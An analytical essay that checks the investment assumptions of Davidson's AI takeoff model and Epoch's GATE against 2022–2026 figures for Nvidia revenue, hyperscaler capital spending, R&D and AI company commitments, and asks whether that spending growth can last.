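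GATE doesn't show whether investment would be profitable for companies either, because its planner counts every benefit to society, including those a company couldn't charge for. Epoch AI chose a planner to avoid what *GATE* calls "potentially arbitrary choices about market structures". Another optional setting reduces research investment to reflect benefits that spill over to others, but GATE, like the FTM, has no firms that compete on price.

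Davidson calls the lack of profit incentives a significant weakness of the FTM, because weak profits could leave AI companies unable to pay for training runs much above $5 billion, even after many investors had woken up to AI's potential. If spending on the largest run stopped growing when takeoff began, only better chips and algorithms could close the gap. In the simple calculation, crossing 4 OOMs would then take about 13 years instead of 7.5. Davidson's plausible range for growth in compute spending, 10–40%, excludes this case, so investment could matter considerably more than its low ranking suggests.

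## Actual spending on AI as a share of world output

If the AI chip market had grown 22% a year from Davidson's figure of $20 billion in 2022, it would have reached about $48 billion in 2026. Nvidia's data centre business took in more than twice that amount in a single quarter, with revenue of $107.6 billion in the three months that ended on 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier.

Many of its customers report this spending as capital expenditure (capex), which covers long-lived assets such as data centres and servers. In *Follow the CAPEX*, the technology blogger Charles Fitzgerald (2026) puts the combined capex of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier.

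The *Statistical Appendix* (2026) of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts world output in 2022 at $102.7 trillion, well above the $85 trillion that Davidson used for most calculations. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) reports an October IMF projection of just over $128 trillion for 2026.

| Period | Basis | World output | AI chips | Capex of the four companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
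| 2022 | Davidson's estimate | $102.7 trillion | $20 billion (0.02%) | – |
| 2024 | Results | $111.6 trillion | – | $250 billion (0.22%) |
| Third quarter of 2025, times four | Results | $118.2 trillion | $205 billion (0.17%) | $457 billion (0.39%) |
| Third quarter of 2026, times four | Results | $128 trillion | $430 billion (0.34%) | $840 billion (0.66%) |
| Full year 2026 | Company guidance | $128 trillion | – | $720–740 billion (0.56–0.58%) |

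After 2022, the chip column shows only Nvidia's data centre revenue. The earlier capex figures follow from Fitzgerald's comparisons. The latest quarter equalled 84% of capex in all of 2024, for example, and $210 billion ÷ 0.84 is $250 billion. To get a share of world output, multiply the quarter by four and divide:

4 × $210 billion ÷ $128 trillion = 0.66%

This overstates the share for the whole year, because spending was lower in the first two quarters. The guidance may understate the share slightly, because Amazon's $220 billion forecast covers cash capex, while Fitzgerald's quarterly figures also include finance leases, which work much like buying equipment on credit.

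### What the dollars buy

Chip revenue is the closest match to the FTM's compute category, which measures chip production. Capex is broader. Alphabet put about 65% of its technical infrastructure investment that quarter into servers and networking equipment and the other 35% into data centres, which last 7 to 40 years. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, accounted for only $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capex.

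Adding capex to chip sales would give almost 1% of world output, but it would count many chips twice. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data centre revenue came from hyperscale customers, the largest cloud companies, whose capex already includes those purchases. The other $47.5 billion came from smaller AI cloud companies, industry and other businesses.

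A rough way to avoid the double counting is to leave out Amazon's spending outside AWS, apply Alphabet's 65% to what remains, and add only Nvidia's sales to the smaller customers:

($210 billion − $27.6 billion) × 0.65 + $47.5 billion ≈ $166 billion a quarter

At an annual rate, that is $664 billion, or 0.52% of world output. This figure includes Google's own AI chips, which Nvidia's revenue excludes, but also servers that do ordinary cloud work. The share that matches the FTM's compute category is therefore probably between 0.34% and 0.52%. Counting Chinese-made chips would raise both percentages.

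The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), estimates that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. The first figure is about $98 billion, less than 0.08% of world output. This is much smaller than the amount spent because most of the money goes on imports, which count towards other countries' GDP. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, grew 8.7% in 2025, up from 5.3% the year before. Furman still expects the buildout to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in US history.

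### Growth against the model's rates

The model's rates are instantaneous, so a 110% rise over a year becomes ln(2.10), or 74%.

| Model category | Model's rate after wake-up | Actual series | Observed rate over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 22% | Nvidia's data centre revenue | 74% |
| Compute | 22% | Capex of the four companies | 61% |
| Hardware R&D | 17% | Nvidia's operating expenses | 45% |

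General inflation and exchange rates account for perhaps four or five percentage points of each observed rate. The pace isn't new. Between 2022 and the latest quarter, AI chip sales rose about 21-fold, or 73% a year, even though the 2022 figure covers the whole market and the latest covers only Nvidia.

Higher chip prices can't explain the difference. At 22% a year, sales would have risen about 2.5-fold, so prices for the same chips would have had to rise more than eightfold to account for the rest. Nvidia's costs also suggest that it is making far more chips. Its gross margin, the part of revenue left after production costs, rose only from 73.4% to 74.8% over the past year. Production costs therefore rose from about $15 billion a quarter to $29 billion, a growth rate of around 65%. Higher component prices may explain some of that growth, but it is well above the 40% that Davidson would have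 found surprising.

It is less clear that the world can build chip factories this fast. Davidson's 22% was for total chip production, and AI chips may have kept displacing other chips on existing production lines. At 22% a year, the whole semiconductor industry's revenue would rise from $550 billion in 2022 to about $1.3 trillion in 2026. Nvidia's data centre revenue is currently running at about a third of that.

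Davidson's forecasts for the years before wake-up were lower still. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he noted that extrapolations of the AI chip market implied 15-fold growth by 2030, then guessed that the market for the chips best suited to AI would grow about fivefold. Nvidia's sales alone had passed the fivefold figure by late 2025 and the 15-fold figure by late 2026.

The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* asked Davidson for the model's earliest surprising and testable predictions, from around 2027. Compute spending can be checked a year before that, and the forecast was far too low. The error is in an input, and users can enter a higher growth rate. The accounts don't show whether the FTM then correctly predicts how automation speeds up research and the economy. The reviewer expected reality to "deviate substantially" from the model, mainly because of new algorithmic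 tricks that it can't represent. Such tricks would not show up in capex.

#### Research spending

The evidence on hardware R&D comes from one company's accounts. Nvidia's operating expenses, which include sales and administration as well as research, rose from $5.8 billion to $9.2 billion a quarter, equivalent to about $14 billion more a year. If all semiconductor R&D had grown from $70 billion in 2022 at the model's pre-wake-up rate of 5%, it would have risen by only about $4 billion over the past year. So if at least a third of Nvidia's increase went to research, and other companies didn't cut back, the industry's R&D is already growing faster than 5%. At 17%, it would have risen by about $22 billion, which is more than Nvidia's entire increase.

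The model counts real research effort, which has grown less than these dollar figures if Nvidia has raised pay or hired from rivals.

Nvidia could afford much more research. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the same quarter, three times its operating expenses. Davidson expected huge spending on chips to justify much larger research budgets. Either Nvidia doesn't think that spending justifies a much larger research budget, or it can't find enough good people to hire.

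Software R&D is harder to compare with actual spending because the model counts research workers, whereas an AI company's costs also include the computing that serves its customers. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, a November 2026 Fortune article about the company's securities filing, reports revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Total operating costs were therefore about $17.6 billion for the quarter, or $70 billion at an annual rate. Davidson's starting figure of $17 billion for the whole world would have reached $46 billion by 2026 if it grew 25% a year. Anthropic's costs alone are higher than that, but the total doesn't show how much went to researchers, so 25% was not necessarily too low.

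### The cost of the largest training run

Davidson guessed that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $4 billion, 400 times the roughly $10 million cost of PaLM, a Google language model from 2022. He noted in a footnote that AI companies can buy computation for about a third of what cloud customers pay, so the real cost might be nearer $1 billion. If spending grew at a constant rate to $4 billion, the largest run in 2026 would cost about $200 million.

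Capex figures show what a company could afford, though not what any one run cost. Alphabet says its servers generally have useful lives of six years, so using $48 billion worth of them for six months would use up about $4 billion of their value, not counting electricity and staff. Alphabet spent around $33 billion on servers and networking in the third quarter, a rate at which it buys $48 billion worth in a little over four months. A $4 billion run was therefore within reach four years before Davidson's date. A company might still choose not to do one, since the same chips could serve paying customers or run experiments.

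### Whether wake-up has happened

Investors have woken up in the model's sense, judging by spending on compute. In a little over four years, Nvidia's share of world output reached about 17 times the share that the whole AI chip market had in 2022. At the model's growth rate after wake-up, that increase would have taken 15 years.

The model's trigger is AI that can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. In 2026, such automation would be worth about $3.8 trillion a year, or 3% of world output. No gain that large is visible in the economy. In the IMF's April figures, world growth at market exchange rates slows from 2.9% in 2025 to 2.6% in 2026, and Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

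This doesn't prove that AI is below the threshold, because AI could be able to do 6% of the work long before it does that much in practice. Davidson calls economic statistics lagging indicators of what AI can do. By late 2026, AI might well be able to do more than 6% of the work.

It seems much less likely to have done so by the time spending took off. By the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia's sales were running at ten times the 2022 market, and growth that fast has to begin well before then. Investors seem to have acted first, based on what they expected AI to become. GATE represents this better than a switch at 6% does because its planner can see the future, although at default settings the planner spends 20% of world output, about 40 times the real figure.

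In the FTM, an early wake-up leaves less room for the compute share to grow later. The share can grow by 2.7 orders of magnitude between 0.02% of world output and the 10% cap, and about 1.2 of those have already occurred. If AI has not yet reached 20% automation, that growth came before takeoff and can't speed it up, but it may make takeoff start sooner.

### Whether the growth can last

If Nvidia's share of world output kept growing as it did over the past year, it would reach 10% in about five years. Its customers could not pay for that out of their current profits. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left from operations after capex, was $62 billion over the past twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, although a European Commission fine and an inventory of AI chips for sale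 also contributed to Alphabet's shortfall.

Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, about $270 billion more than the midpoint of their 2026 guidance. That would be growth of 31%, half the recent rate but still above the model's 22%. Unless their operations brought in roughly $200 billion more, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. Amazon expects to be able to raise AWS's revenue by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would help. Meta's case depends more on future efficiency. It says its AI model Muse is very expensive to run, but that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and therefore profitable once revenue grows.

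Companies have also committed to future spending. Alphabet has future purchase commitments of $924 billion, plus $152 billion in leases that have yet to begin and other obligations. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, more than three years of production at its current costs. Anthropic's filing discloses about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Adding these sums together would count some spending more than once, because when an AI developer agrees to rent computing, its cloud provider orders equipment to supply it, and Nvidia then orders parts.

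The whole chain of spending depends on whether the customers at the end of it can pay. Anthropic's commitments equal 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Revenue won't stay at that rate, since it was only $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025, but growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Anthropic needs a lot more growth to meet its commitments, though much less than it has had recently.

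Supply is also a limit, as Davidson expected. Microsoft cut its 2026 capex forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Nvidia expects revenue to rise 12% to $130 billion in its next quarter, but that quarter has an extra week, so revenue per week would rise by only about 4%. The forecast includes no sales of data centre computing to China, and it may be cautious. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects growth of about 75% over its next financial year, equivalent to 56% a year compounded continuously.

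Shareholders are less confident. 24/7 Wall St. reported in December that an index of chip stocks had lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026), attributed the sell-off to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. Nvidia gave its 75% outlook after the worst day of the sell-off, so the fall had not yet led it to expect fewer orders.

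The smaller AI cloud companies are probably the most exposed if lenders become less willing to fund AI spending. Nvidia's sales to the group that includes them grew 195% in a year, compared with about 71% for hyperscale customers, and now make up 44% of its data centre revenue. Amazon can pay for chips with money from its other businesses, but a company such as CoreWeave, whose main business is renting out AI computing, has much less other income to draw on.
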